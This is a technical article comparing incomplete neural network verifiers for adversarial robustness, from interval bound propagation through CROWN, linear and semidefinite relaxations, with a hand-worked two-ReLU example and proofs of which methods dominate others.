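# Comparing incomplete neural network verifiers: tightness and cost

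## Sound bounds and the six families of incomplete verifier

Neural network verification is the task of proving that a trained network behaves as it should on every input in a given set. The most studied case is robustness to adversarial examples, which are inputs, typically images, with changes too small for a person to notice that make the network misclassify them. Testing can find such inputs but cannot rule them out, because the set around even one small image contains far more images than anyone could try. A verifier is a program that attempts the proof. An incomplete verifier never certifies a false property but may fail to certify a true one, and it can run on networks that exact methods cannot handle. Incomplete verifiers differ in how much they overestimate the range of outputs the network can produce, and those that overestimate less usually need more computation.

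### The verification problem

A feedforward ReLU network alternates two steps. The affine step multiplies the current vector r by a weight matrix and adds a bias, giving z = Wr + b. The activation step applies the rectified linear unit (ReLU) to each entry of z, giving r = max(z, 0). Each entry is a neuron, with z as its input and r as its output. The last affine step gives one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score.

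Let x₀ be an input that the network classifies correctly. The input set is the box of all x whose coordinates each lie within a radius ε of the matching coordinate of x₀, also called an ℓ∞ ball. For an image with pixel values from 0 to 1, ε = 0.1 lets every pixel change at once by up to a tenth of the full range. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the score of one rival class. The network is robust at x₀ if the smallest margin over the box is positive for every rival, so a ten-class problem requires nine minimisations.

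The verifier can make the margin a single output of the network by subtracting the rival class's row from the correct class's row in the last weight matrix. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, recommend this over bounding the two scores separately, since the worst cases for the two scores may occur at different inputs. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, maximise the rival's score minus the correct class's and look for a negative upper bound, which is the same test with the sign flipped.

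A lower bound on the margin is sound if no input in the box has a smaller margin. Suppose the true minimum is 0.8. A verifier that returns 0.3 has proved robustness, because every margin in the box is at least 0.3. A verifier that returns −0.5 is also sound but has proved nothing, because it could return the same bound for a network whose true minimum is −0.2, which misclassifies some input in the box. Maleki, Sadig and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations*, call this outcome inconclusive. A robust input with this result is a false negative.

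Computing the true minimum would settle every case, but the problem is NP-complete. Li, Xie and Li (2020) report in *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness, that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time verifier can guarantee even a constant fraction of the radius that an exact method would certify. Any fast method that has to work on arbitrary networks will therefore be loose on some of them.

Incomplete verifiers get their bounds from relaxations, which are enlarged sets that contain every value a layer can take. When the verifier maps one of these sets through a layer, the set it computes must contain the true image, a general condition given in *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026). If every layer meets this condition, the final set contains every possible output, so the minimum over that set is never higher than the true minimum. This argument assumes exact real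 arithmetic, but computers round, so a tool that ignores rounding can in principle certify something false. In *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, Singh, Gehr and colleagues built their verifier DeepZ to be sound under floating-point arithmetic as well.

### Unstable neurons and intermediate bounds

An affine step maps one polytope to another without error, so the difficulty comes from the ReLUs, and only from some of them. Suppose a verifier has bounds l ≤ z ≤ u on a neuron's input z that hold over the whole box. If l ≥ 0, the output r equals z, and if u ≤ 0, r is 0. In both cases the neuron is stable and acts as a linear function. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable. The graph of r against z then bends at zero, so the set of possible (z, r) pairs is not convex, and the verifier has to replace it with a larger set.

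The bounds l and u are called intermediate bounds. They are easy to compute exactly for the first hidden layer, because each z there is a linear function of an input that ranges over a box. From the second layer on, the verifier has to rely on relaxations of the earlier layers. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang et al., 2019) describes the usual recursion, which treats each hidden neuron as the output of a shorter network, bounds it from below and above, and then moves on to the next layer. This requires solving two bounding problems per neuron, possibly millions in all, so a verifier often uses a faster method for the intermediate bounds than for the final margin.

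The tightest convex set around an unstable ReLU is a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), whose area is −lu/2. With l = −1 and u = 1 the area is ½. If the verifier can only establish −2 and 2 for the same neuron, the area is 2, four times as large. Loose bounds can also make a stable neuron appear unstable. A neuron whose input really ranges from 0.1 to 0.9 needs no relaxation, but a verifier that has computed bounds of −0.2 and 1.2 must relax it. The resulting error carries into the next layer, where it widens l and u again. Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues (2021) warn in *PRIMA* that when a verifier relaxes neurons separately, the error can grow exponentially with depth. Two verifiers may therefore apply the same type of relaxation to every ReLU and still return different margins, only because one started from tighter values of l and u.

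### Six ways to relax a ReLU

Li and colleagues also cover methods that bound how fast a network's output can change, and randomised methods whose guarantees hold only with high probability. The six families here are deterministic, and all replace the ReLU with something easier to analyse. They appear in order of how much information each keeps about the relations between neurons.

Interval bound propagation (IBP) keeps two numbers per neuron. At an affine step it takes the centre and half-width of each incoming interval; the new centres are W times the old ones plus b, and the new half-widths are |W| times the old ones, where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. At a ReLU both endpoints pass through the function, so that an unstable neuron gets

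0 ≤ r ≤ u

and nothing more. In the plane of z and r this is a rectangle, and it contains the corner z = l, r = u, although the real neuron outputs 0 when its input is l. IBP also drops every relation between one neuron and another, and unlike the other five families it loses information at affine steps too. If two neurons both carry the value x, with x between −1 and 1, their difference is always 0, yet interval arithmetic gives the range −2 to 2.

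A zonotope describes each neuron as a centre plus a weighted sum of error terms, z = c + g₁e₁ + … + gₙeₙ, where each e ranges over [−1, 1] and all neurons share the same terms. Two copies of x have the same weights on the same terms, so their difference comes out as exactly 0, and affine steps cost nothing. For an unstable ReLU, DeepZ uses the band

λz ≤ r ≤ λ(z − l), with λ = u/(u − l).

*Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) gives the band as r = λz + b/2 + (b/2)e, with b = −ul/(u − l) and e a fresh error term. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) works through the case l = −1 and u = 1, where the band is a parallelogram centred on z = 0, r = 0.25. Its lower edge is below zero when z is negative, so the relaxation admits negative outputs that no ReLU can produce. The fresh error term loses more precision, because it varies independently of all the others.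 Each unstable neuron adds one, as *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) illustrates on a small network. If two copies of x go through separate ReLUs, they pick up different error terms, so the zonotope allows their outputs to differ even though they are always equal.

The third family gives each unstable neuron one line above and one line below, and the two need not be parallel. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced it as CROWN, and a method called DeepPoly uses the same lines for ReLU:

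αz ≤ r ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with α a fixed number from 0 to 1.

Zhang and colleagues set α = 1 when u ≥ |l| and α = 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU. The verifier then works backwards from the margin, a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs. It substitutes the neuron's lower line where the weight is positive and the upper line where it is negative. The result is a linear function of that layer's inputs z, hence of the previous layer's outputs, and the verifier repeats the substitution until only the network's input x remains. This gives margin ≥ a·x + d for all x in the box. The minimum of the right-hand side is a·x₀ − ε(|a₁| + … + |aₙ|) + d, which can be computed without a solver. The ReLU's true output satisfies both r ≥ 0 and r ≥ z, but CROWN keeps only one of these lower bounds for each neuron, and the area rule chooses which without regard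 to the neuron's effect on the margin.

Optimised linear bounds recover that loss. The full linear program (LP) imposes the whole triangle on every unstable neuron:

r ≥ 0, r ≥ z, r ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

A solver then minimises the margin over all inputs and neuron values that satisfy these inequalities and the affine equations. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced α-CROWN, which keeps CROWN's single lower line but treats each slope α as adjustable, and uses gradient steps to raise the final bound while holding every slope between 0 and 1. Any slopes in that range give a sound bound, so a user can stop after any number of steps. With no steps, the method is DeepPoly, as *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (Le, Duong and colleagues, 2026) points out. The reason to optimise the final bound directly is that tighter lines at individual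 neurons sometimes lead to looser bounds, according to *Fastened CROWN* (2019). The LP holds the intermediate bounds l and u constant, whereas in α-CROWN they depend on the slopes in earlier layers, so the same gradient steps can tighten them. Neither method has any constraint that involves two ReLUs at once. For example, two neurons with the same input z between −1 and 1 always have the same output, but at z = 0 the two triangles permit r₁ = ½ alongside r₂ = 0. The best bound obtainable without such joint constraints is the single-neuron barrier.

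Multi-neuron relaxations add the missing joint constraints. For a group of k neurons, the verifier computes linear inequalities on all 2k quantities z₁, …, z_k, r₁, …, r_k that describe (or slightly overestimate) the convex hull of the group's possible input-output combinations. For the two neurons with a common input, the hull includes the equation r₁ = r₂. The exact hull of a whole layer is impractical to compute, so PRIMA, the verifier of Müller and colleagues, takes overlapping groups of typically three to five neurons. It first encloses each group's possible inputs in a polytope with 3ᵏ − 1 constraints (26 for three neurons, 242 for five). It then cuts that polytope along the planes where one of the inputs is zero, so that every ReLU is linear on each piece, and combines the pieces into one convex set over inputs and outputs. The resulting inequalities go into an LP alongside the triangle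 constraints. PRIMA loses precision because the enclosing polytope only approximates the group's possible inputs, and because two neurons that share no group have no direct joint constraint.

Semidefinite relaxations use products of neuron values. Raghunathan and colleagues start from an exact restatement, in which r = max(z, 0) holds precisely when

r² = rz, r ≥ z, r ≥ 0.

The equation makes r either 0 or z, and the inequalities select the larger. To remove the products, the method collects the number 1, the inputs and all the neuron outputs in one vector v, and introduces a matrix P to stand for vvᵀ, the table of all pairwise products. Every constraint is then linear in the entries of P. A matrix has the form vvᵀ exactly when it is positive semidefinite (it has no negative eigenvalues) and has rank one. Only the rank condition is not convex, and dropping it leaves a semidefinite program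 (SDP), in which the entry for r₁r₂ need no longer equal r₁ times r₂. The semidefinite condition still constrains the table as a whole, which links neurons within a layer and across layers. Intermediate bounds enter through the inequality z² ≤ (l + u)z − lu, which holds for any z between l and u. For a single neuron whose z is itself a network input, the constraints imply the upper bound r ≤ (z + √((l + u)z − lu))/2. This curve meets the triangle's upper line at z = l and z = u, but the SDP doesn't include that line as a constraint unless an implementer adds it. Maleki and colleagues use an intermediate design that keeps the triangles, introduces only selected products, and imposes the semidefinite condition on 2 × 2 blocks of the table.

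### Exact solvers, attacks and branch and bound

A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) gives each unstable neuron a switch d that must equal 0 or 1. Besides r ≥ 0 and r ≥ z it imposes

r ≤ ud and r ≤ z − l(1 − d).

With d = 1 these constraints force r = z, and with d = 0 they force r = 0, so the encoding is exact. If d may take any value between 0 and 1, the constraints reduce to the triangle. Given enough time, the solver returns the true minimum margin, which is needed to measure how loose a bound is, rather than only which of two bounds is looser. The worst-case running time grows exponentially with the number of unstable neurons, so researchers set time limits. Gowal and colleagues allowed the commercial solver Gurobi ten minutes per test image, fell back on the LP when time ran out, and counted the image as attackable if the LP failed too. The resulting error rate is an upper bound on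 the true one, even though it comes from an exact method.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is an attack that gives an upper bound on the minimum margin, whereas a verifier gives a lower bound. It starts somewhere in the box, takes repeated steps that lower the margin, and after each step moves any coordinate that has left the box back to its edge. The point where it stops is a real input, so the margin there is at least as large as the true minimum. A negative margin disproves robustness, but a positive one doesn't prove it. For one handwritten eight, Gowal and colleagues ran 200 steps from each of 10 random starts at ε = 0.1 and found no error, but exhaustive search found an image in the same box that the network classified as a two. In a comparison, the share of images that are correctly classified and survive the attack is an upper limit on certified accuracy, the share that any sound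 verifier can prove robust. Some images will be neither broken nor certified, because either the attack was too weak or the verifier too loose, and the size of this group doesn't show which.

Branch and bound applies an incomplete verifier repeatedly to smaller cases. When the first bound is negative, the program picks an unstable neuron and splits the problem into the cases z ≥ 0 and z < 0. That ReLU is linear in each case, so the bound tends to improve, and the smaller of the two bounds is valid for the original box. The program repeats this on whichever cases remain unproved. Xu and colleagues prove that with CROWN-style bounds the search can remain incomplete even after every unstable neuron has been split. These bounds do not account for contradictions between the chosen cases, for instance when one neuron cannot be negative while another is positive, so the program can get stuck on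 a combination that no input produces. Checking those final cases with an LP restores completeness. A result obtained with branching therefore depends on the relaxation, the search and the time limit. α,β-CROWN, a widely used tool that combines optimised linear bounds with branch and bound, may certify an image on which α-CROWN alone returns a negative bound. A looser relaxation that runs fast enough to examine thousands of cases can also outperform a tighter one that examines only a few dozen.

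## One small network bounded by every method

A network with two inputs and two ReLUs is small enough to bound by hand with all six families. The inputs x₁ and x₂ each range over [−1, 1], and

z₁ = x₁ + x₂ + 0.2, z₂ = x₁ − x₂ + 0.2,

r₁ = max(z₁, 0), r₂ = max(z₂, 0), y = r₁ + r₂.

*An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019), which introduced DeepPoly, uses the same weights in its worked examples, but without the bias of 0.2. Both neurons are unstable, with each z ranging from l = −1.8 to u = 2.2. The bias makes this range slightly asymmetric around zero, which affects the lower bounds.

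The true range of y is [0, 2.4]. Each ReLU is convex in the inputs, so y is too, and it reaches its maximum at a corner of the square. The two ReLU outputs are 2.2 and 0.2 at (1, 1) and 0.2 and 2.2 at (1, −1), while their sum is only 0.2 at the two corners with x₁ = −1. Every point with x₁ = 1 reaches the maximum of 2.4, because z₁ = 1.2 + x₂ and z₂ = 1.2 − x₂ are both positive there and x₂ cancels. The minimum is 0, for instance at (−1, 0), where z₁ and z₂ both equal −0.8.

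| Method | Lower bound on y | Upper bound on y |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bound propagation | 0 | 4.4 |
| Zonotope | −0.88 | 3.3 |
| CROWN, default slope | −1.6 | 3.3 |
| α-CROWN | 0 | 3.3 |
| Triangle linear program | 0 | 3.3 |
| Semidefinite relaxation | 0 | about 2.76 |
| Joint relaxation of both neurons | 0 | 2.4 |
| True value | 0 | 2.4 |

### Upper bounds

Interval arithmetic gives each r the range [0, 2.2] and adds the two ranges, so y ≤ 4.4. No input comes near this value. The first neuron reaches 2.2 only when x₂ = 1 and the second only when x₂ = −1, but the intervals don't record that both neurons depend on the same x₂.

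The zonotope does keep that record. Its slope is λ = u/(u − l) = 2.2/4 = 0.55, and the weight on each fresh error term is −ul/(2(u − l)) = 3.96/8 = 0.495. Substituting the formulas for z₁ and z₂ gives

r₁ = 0.605 + 0.55x₁ + 0.55x₂ + 0.495e₁

r₂ = 0.605 + 0.55x₁ − 0.55x₂ + 0.495e₂

y = 1.21 + 1.1x₁ + 0.495e₁ + 0.495e₂.

The x₂ terms cancel, as they should. Setting x₁, e₁ and e₂ all to 1 gives 1.21 + 1.1 + 0.99 = 3.3.

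CROWN arrives at the same number by substitution. Both outputs enter y with positive weight, so an upper bound needs only the upper line of each neuron, r ≤ 0.55(z + 1.8) = 0.55z + 0.99. Adding the two lines and using z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁ + 0.4 gives

y ≤ 0.55(z₁ + z₂) + 1.98 = 1.1x₁ + 2.2 ≤ 3.3.

The triangle linear program also gives 3.3. Its value can't be higher because it contains the same two upper lines. At x = (1, 0) both z's equal 1.2, and the triangle allows each r to reach 0.66 + 0.99 = 1.65, where the real neuron outputs 1.2, so the value can't be lower either. Gradient steps don't improve α-CROWN's bound here, because they tune only the lower lines, which the upper bound doesn't use. So 3.3 is the single-neuron barrier for this network, and the zonotope, CROWN, α-CROWN and the linear program all give that bound.

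The semidefinite relaxation takes more work. Any positive semidefinite matrix P whose corner entry is 1 contains the average products of the entries of some random vector (1, x₁, x₂, r₁, r₂). Solving the SDP therefore means choosing random inputs and outputs that maximise the average of y while satisfying the constraints on average. If E denotes the average, the input constraints become E[x₁²] ≤ 1 and E[x₂²] ≤ 1, and the ReLU equation becomes E[r²] = E[rz] for each neuron.

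That equation limits E[r]. Expanding the square shows that E[(r − z/2)²] = E[z²]/4, and an average is never larger than the square root of the average square, so

E[r] ≤ (E[z] + √E[z²])/2.

Raghunathan and colleagues give a geometric version of this step, in which r lies on a circle centred at z/2. Summing over the two neurons bounds y by half of E[z₁] + E[z₂] plus half of √E[z₁²] + √E[z₂²]. The first sum is 2E[x₁] + 0.4, which is at most 2.4, since E[x₁²] ≤ 1 forces E[x₁] ≤ 1. For the second, the cross terms in x₁x₂ and x₂ cancel between the neurons:

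E[z₁²] + E[z₂²] = 2E[(x₁ + 0.2)²] + 2E[x₂²] ≤ 2(1.44) + 2 = 4.88.

Two square roots whose contents sum to 4.88 add up to at most √(2 × 4.88) = 2√2.44, so y ≤ 1.2 + √2.44 ≈ 2.762. The SDP improves on the linear program because any correlation between the inputs that raises the second moment of z₁ lowers that of z₂ by the same amount, so the two neurons can't both have the largest possible error.

This limit is also the SDP's exact value, because one feasible choice reaches it. Fix x₁ = 1 and let x₂ be +1 or −1 by a fair coin, so that its mean is 0 and its second moment is 1. Then z₁ = 1.2 + x₂ and z₂ = 1.2 − x₂, each with second moment 2.44. Now set

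r₁ = c + x₂/2, r₂ = c − x₂/2, with c = (1.2 + √2.44)/2 ≈ 1.381.

For the first neuron, E[r₁²] = c² + 0.25 and E[r₁z₁] = 1.2c + 0.5. These are equal because c is the positive root of c² − 1.2c − 0.25 = 0. The second neuron works the same way. The inequalities r ≥ 0 and r ≥ z also hold on average, since c ≈ 1.381 exceeds 1.2. The average of y is 2c, or 1.2 + √2.44.

Neither outcome of the coin obeys the ReLU. When x₂ = 1, z₁ is 2.2 but r₁ is only 1.88, so r₁² falls short of r₁z₁ by 0.6. When x₂ = −1, z₁ is 0.2 and r₁ is 0.88, so r₁² exceeds r₁z₁ by 0.6. The SDP constrains only the average, where the two errors cancel. Adding the triangle's upper line wouldn't tighten the bound, because the line permits r₁ up to 1.65 at z₁ = 1.2 and the solution's average r₁ is only 1.381. Maleki and colleagues can guarantee that an SDP is at least as tight as the linear program only when it includes the linear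 program's constraints, but in this network the SDP is tighter without them.

A joint relaxation closes the remaining gap. The pair (z₁, z₂) can't be anywhere in the square [−1.8, 2.2] × [−1.8, 2.2]. It stays inside a tilted square with

−1.6 ≤ z₁ + z₂ ≤ 2.4 and −2 ≤ z₁ − z₂ ≤ 2.

Since y is convex, its value at any input is at most the weighted average of its values at the corners. Those are 2.4 on the side x₁ = 1 and 0.2 on the side x₁ = −1, so y ≤ 1.3 + 1.1x₁. In terms of the neurons' inputs this reads

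r₁ + r₂ ≤ 0.55(z₁ + z₂) + 1.08.

The sum of the two separate triangle lines has the same slope as the joint inequality but a constant of 1.98, so the joint inequality is lower by 0.9 everywhere. At x₁ = 1, the joint inequality gives 2.4, the true maximum.

Singh, Ganvir and colleagues use this construction in their k-ReLU framework, presented in *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification*. For the network without the bias, they derive 2r₁ + 2r₂ − z₁ − z₂ ≤ 2, which bounds the sum by 2, where the triangles give 3. They also bound r₁ + 2r₂, and the joint constraint lowers that bound from 5 to 4, enough to prove the property in their example. Their method describes the inputs of a pair of neurons by limits on z₁, z₂, z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂. With weights of 1 and −1, those limits describe the true shape exactly. Other weights would usually leave some slack, so this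 example makes the method look slightly tighter than it usually is. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* proves that a joint relaxation can be exact for every network with one hidden layer, given a large enough group of neurons, according to Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024). They show in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* that this fails for deeper networks.

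The upper bounds thus form a clean ladder, from 4.4 through 3.3 and 2.76 to 2.4, with one complication. The barrier at 3.3 holds for relaxations in which each r depends on the inputs only through its own z. Huchette, Ma and colleagues, in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020), relax one ReLU at a time but over all the inputs that feed it. Applied here, that relaxation includes

r₁ ≤ 1.1 + 0.1x₁ + x₂ and r₂ ≤ 1.1 + 0.1x₁ − x₂.

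Both need checking only at the four corners, because a ReLU of a linear function is convex. Their sum is 2.2 + 0.2x₁, which is at most 2.4. So for this network, the exact maximum doesn't require any constraint that involves two ReLUs together.

These differences affect whether a method can certify an input. If a classifier's margin were 3 − y, its true minimum would be 0.6 and the network would be robust. Interval arithmetic would give a lower bound of −1.4, and the four methods that bound y by 3.3 would give −0.3. Only the SDP, with a bound of about 0.24, and the methods that bound y by 2.4 would certify the input.

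### Lower bounds

The ordering of methods by tightness doesn't hold for the lower bound. Passing each range through the ReLU gives outputs of at least 0, so interval arithmetic returns y ≥ 0. This bound is exact because both neurons are 0 at the same input. Losing track of x₂ doesn't loosen the bound when the minimum doesn't depend on it.

The zonotope's formula for y is smallest at x₁ = e₁ = e₂ = −1, where it equals 1.21 − 1.1 − 0.99 = −0.88. The lower edge of the zonotope's band here is the line 0.55z.

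For CROWN, u = 2.2 is larger than |l| = 1.8, so the default rule picks α = 1 for both neurons, and

y ≥ z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁ + 0.4 ≥ −1.6.

CROWN usually takes more computation than the zonotope, which takes more than intervals, but on this network the lower bounds rank in the reverse order, with intervals tightest and CROWN loosest. For a margin of y + 1, whose true minimum is 1, interval arithmetic would certify the input with a lower bound of 1 and the zonotope would certify it with 0.12, but CROWN would fail with −0.6.

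α-CROWN repairs this by adjusting the slopes. With slopes α₁ and α₂ the lower bound is the minimum of α₁z₁ + α₂z₂ over the square, which works out to

−0.8(α₁ + α₂) − |α₁ − α₂|.

The bound improves as both slopes fall from α₁ = α₂ = 1. Gradient steps of size 0.5 take the slopes to 0.6, 0.2 and then the limit at 0, while the bound rises from −1.6 to −0.96, −0.32 and 0. The triangle program needs no tuning because it keeps both r ≥ 0 and r ≥ z, and its minimum is 0. The SDP and the joint relaxation also include r ≥ 0 and return 0. CROWN could in principle keep both lines too, but Singh and colleagues rule this out for DeepPoly because the number of constraints could grow rapidly as the analysis moves through the layers.

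If y were the input to another ReLU, CROWN's lower bound of −1.6 would make that neuron look unstable, while the interval lower bound of 0 would show that it is stable.

### Why the smallest area gave the worst bound

CROWN's area rule seems sensible, but it loosens the lower bound on y in this network. For each neuron, the area between the lower and upper lines is ½ × 2.2 × 4 = 4.4 with slope 0 and ½ × 1.8 × 4 = 3.6 with slope 1, so the rule takes slope 1. If both neurons share a slope α, the area is 4.4 − 0.8α and the lower bound on y is −1.6α, so increasing α shrinks the area but loosens the bound. The zonotope corresponds to α = 0.55, with an area of 3.96 and a bound of −0.88.

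The two quantities rank the lines differently because the area counts every z from −1.8 to 2.2 equally, whereas the bound depends on the worst input. The line r ≥ z is better for positive z, but minimising y drives z₁ and z₂ towards negative values, where it is loosest. At x = (−1, 0) it allows each output to be as low as −0.8, while r ≥ 0 is exact.

Zonotopes have a similar problem, and they allow fewer choices because the two edges of a zonotope's band share one slope. Singh and colleagues proved for DeepZ that λ = u/(u − l) gives the band of least area, and in this network that slope also gives the best upper bound a zonotope of this type can reach. A slope of 0 would give the exact lower bound, but the band would become the interval rectangle, with an area of 8.8, and the upper bound would go back to 4.4. No single slope is therefore best for both ends of the range.

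Slope 1 is still a reasonable default. If the bias rises from 0.2 to 1.2, each z ranges from −0.8 to 3.2. CROWN again picks slope 1, which gives y ≥ 2x₁ + 2.4 ≥ 0.4. This bound is exact, since both outputs equal 0.2 at (−1, 0). Interval arithmetic still returns 0. For this pair of neurons, the area rule selects slope 1 whenever the bias is above 0, but slope 1 gives the better bound only when the bias is above 1. When the bias is exactly 0, the two areas are equal, so the choice depends on how the implementation breaks the tie. The rule of Zhang and colleagues takes slope 1, which gives −2, while DeepPoly's takes slope 0, which gives the exact value of 0. Two tools classed as the same method can therefore return different bounds for the same network. Tuning the slopes, as α-CROWN does, would bring both bounds to 0.

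## Which rankings are proved and which pairs have no fixed order

On the small network, interval arithmetic gave the best lower bound and CROWN the worst, so no ranking of the six families holds for every network and every output. Some pairs of methods do have a fixed order, but only when the comparison meets certain conditions. Method A dominates method B if A's bound is never looser than B's under those conditions.

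### Why adding constraints can only tighten a bound

Let S and T be the sets of neuron values that two relaxations allow. If S lies inside T, the smallest margin over S is at least the smallest margin over T. Adding a constraint to a relaxation removes points from its set or leaves the set unchanged, so the lower bound rises or stays the same. Some constraints introduce extra variables, such as the products in an SDP. The argument then applies to the set of neuron values for which suitable extra variables exist.

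The proof requires everything else to be equal, and comparisons most easily break this condition when the methods use different intermediate bounds. If one method has more constraints but wider intermediate bounds, its triangles are larger, so neither method's feasible set need contain the other's, and the proof does not show which method is tighter.

The ranking also depends on the solver finishing. *Bound Tightening using Rolling-Horizon Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (Zhao, Hijazi and colleagues, 2024) computes intermediate bounds by solving a mixed-integer program for each neuron, either over all the preceding layers or over a window of the last few. The window leaves out constraints, so its bounds should never be tighter. But on a benchmark of handwritten-digit classifiers, the windowed version's intervals had an average width of 12.38, narrower than the full version's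 12.87. The likely cause is the 30-second limit on each problem, which the larger problems are more likely to hit.

### One limit for every method that relaxes ReLUs separately

Salman and colleagues proved that a large group of methods shares a single ceiling. Their framework starts from the exact problem, which minimises the margin subject to z = Wr + b and r = σ(z) at every layer, where σ is the activation function. A layer-wise relaxation replaces r = σ(z) with

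f(z) ≤ r ≤ g(z), where f is convex and g is concave.

The tightest choice takes the greatest convex function below σ and the smallest concave function above it. For a ReLU these form the triangle.

Lagrangian duality is another way to get a bound. It multiplies each equation by an adjustable number (a multiplier), adds the results to the objective, and minimises the total. Any multipliers give a sound bound, and the dual problem is to find those that give the tightest one. A verifier can apply this to the exact problem, without relaxing the ReLU, which might be expected to give a tighter bound than the triangle relaxation.

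Two theorems together show that the triangle linear program's optimum equals the best bound available from the dual of the exact problem. Theorem 4.1 shows that the relaxed problem has the same optimum as its own dual (strong duality) if f and g have bounded slope between l and u. Theorem 4.2 shows that the dual of the exact problem has the same optimum as the dual of the tightest layer-wise relaxation if no two outputs of an activation layer depend on the same input to that layer. ReLU, sigmoid and tanh layers meet this condition, as does max pooling over disjoint windows.

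For ReLUs, once the multipliers are fixed, the minimisation splits into a separate problem for each neuron, which is to minimise μz − λ max(z, 0) over z between l and u. This objective is linear in the pair (z, r), where r = max(z, 0), and the pair lies on the ReLU's graph. A linear function has the same minimum over a set as over its convex hull, and the convex hull of this graph is the triangle. Replacing the ReLU with the triangle therefore doesn't change the minimum.

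The small network shows the effect in numbers. To bound y = r₁ + r₂ from above, put the same multiplier μ on both equations for z. The dual bound is the largest value of μ(z₁ + z₂) over the input square, plus twice the largest value of max(z, 0) − μz for z between −1.8 and 2.2:

y ≤ 2.4μ + 2 max(2.2(1 − μ), 1.8μ).

At μ = 0 this bound is 4.4, the same as the interval bound, and at μ = 1 it is 6. It is lowest at μ = 0.55, where it is 1.32 + 1.98 = 3.3. Unequal multipliers can't lower it further, because the bound is convex in the two multipliers and doesn't change when they are swapped. The triangle relaxation also gives 3.3, even though this calculation used the exact ReLU throughout.

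Most of the fast methods fit this framework as looser versions of the triangle. Fast-Lin, an early backward-substitution method from 2018, uses the same parallel lines as DeepZ, while CROWN and DeepPoly allow a different lower slope. Wong and Kolter's 2018 method works on the dual problem and sets all the multipliers in one backward pass, which Salman and colleagues show amounts to choosing a lower slope α between 0 and 1. Setting α = u/(u − l) gives Fast-Lin, and choosing α by CROWN's adaptive rule gives CROWN. In every case the lower line αz lies on or below max(z, 0), so the method's set contains the triangle. With the same intermediate bounds, none of these methods can give tighter bounds than the triangle linear program.

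The linear program still sets the limit on tightness when the methods compute their own intermediate bounds, provided it also computes its own by solving for the range of every hidden neuron in turn. If its bounds are at least as tight as another method's up to some layer, its triangles are no larger than that method's relaxations, so its bounds at the next layer are also at least as tight. The same argument applies at each layer up to the output. This limit is the strict form of the single-neuron barrier, and in Salman and colleagues' experiments it often fell well short of the true answer.

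The barrier doesn't apply to the relaxation that gave the small network its exact maximum of 2.4 by connecting each r to all the inputs that feed the neuron. In *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020) derive this relaxation for any ReLU whose inputs range over a box, and prove that its upper bound can be tighter than the triangle's by an amount proportional to the number of inputs. The full description may need many inequalities (up to 1,260 for a neuron with ten inputs), so their algorithms generate them only as needed. A procedure can go beyond the barrier without handling the ReLUs' on-off variables explicitly, although Zhao and colleagues conclude otherwise. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues do so with linear inequalities alone, and the SDP that gave 2.76 on the small network didn't use on-off variables either.

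### How α-CROWN reaches the linear program, and when it does better

For fixed intermediate bounds, some choice of slopes makes CROWN's bound equal to the linear program's optimum. The dual of the linear program assigns a nonnegative weight to each inequality, and the weighted sum of the inequalities proves the optimum. Let a be the weight on r ≥ z and b the weight on r ≥ 0. Their weighted sum is (a + b)r ≥ az, or

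r ≥ αz, with α = a/(a + b).

This α lies between 0 and 1, so one line with the right slope can replace both inequalities. Putting weight on both a neuron's upper and lower lines would only add slack, so an optimal proof can always use just one of them, as CROWN does. Zhao and colleagues state that α-CROWN matches the barrier. This is correct as a limit, but a run that stops early may fall short.

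Since its slopes also affect later intermediate bounds, α-CROWN can do better than a linear program that keeps those bounds fixed. A second layer on the small network is enough to show this. Let the margin be

m = max(y + 2, 0) − max(y, 0) − 1.

Since y is never negative, m equals 1 for every input. CROWN's default slopes give −1.6 ≤ y ≤ 3.3, so CROWN treats the ReLU on y as unstable, with upper line 0.673(y + 1.6). In a linear program that keeps these bounds, the first layer's triangles still imply y ≥ 0, but the upper line stays fixed and allows the ReLU to output 1.08 when y = 0. The program therefore gives only m ≥ −0.08 and fails to certify the network, whose true margin is 1.

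α-CROWN lowers the first layer's slopes to 0, which raises the lower bound on y to 0. The ReLU on y is then stable, the two copies of y cancel, and the bound is exactly 1. A linear program that recomputes the range of y also finds y ≥ 0 and also returns 1. Joint tuning therefore beats a linear program with inherited intermediate bounds, but not one that solves for every intermediate bound itself. It can equal the latter if every intermediate bound has its own slopes and the optimisation runs to the end.

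### From the linear program to the semidefinite program

The containment argument also orders the relaxations that use products of neuron values. Maleki and colleagues add selected products and 2 × 2 semidefinite conditions to the triangle linear program, which gives an intermediate relaxation that is a second-order cone program (SOCP). By their Lemma 3.1, selecting more pairs of values to multiply can't loosen the bound, as long as the variable bounds stay the same.

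The proof needs one step beyond plain containment. The equation for r² combines the products that the program leaves out into a single leftover term with an upper and a lower limit. Selecting a product removes it from this term and changes the term's limits, but the new constraints keep the product within the range that the old limits allowed for it. Any solution with more pairs can therefore be turned into a solution with fewer pairs and the same margin. The lemma covers only adding pairs, and swapping one pair for another may raise or lower the bound.

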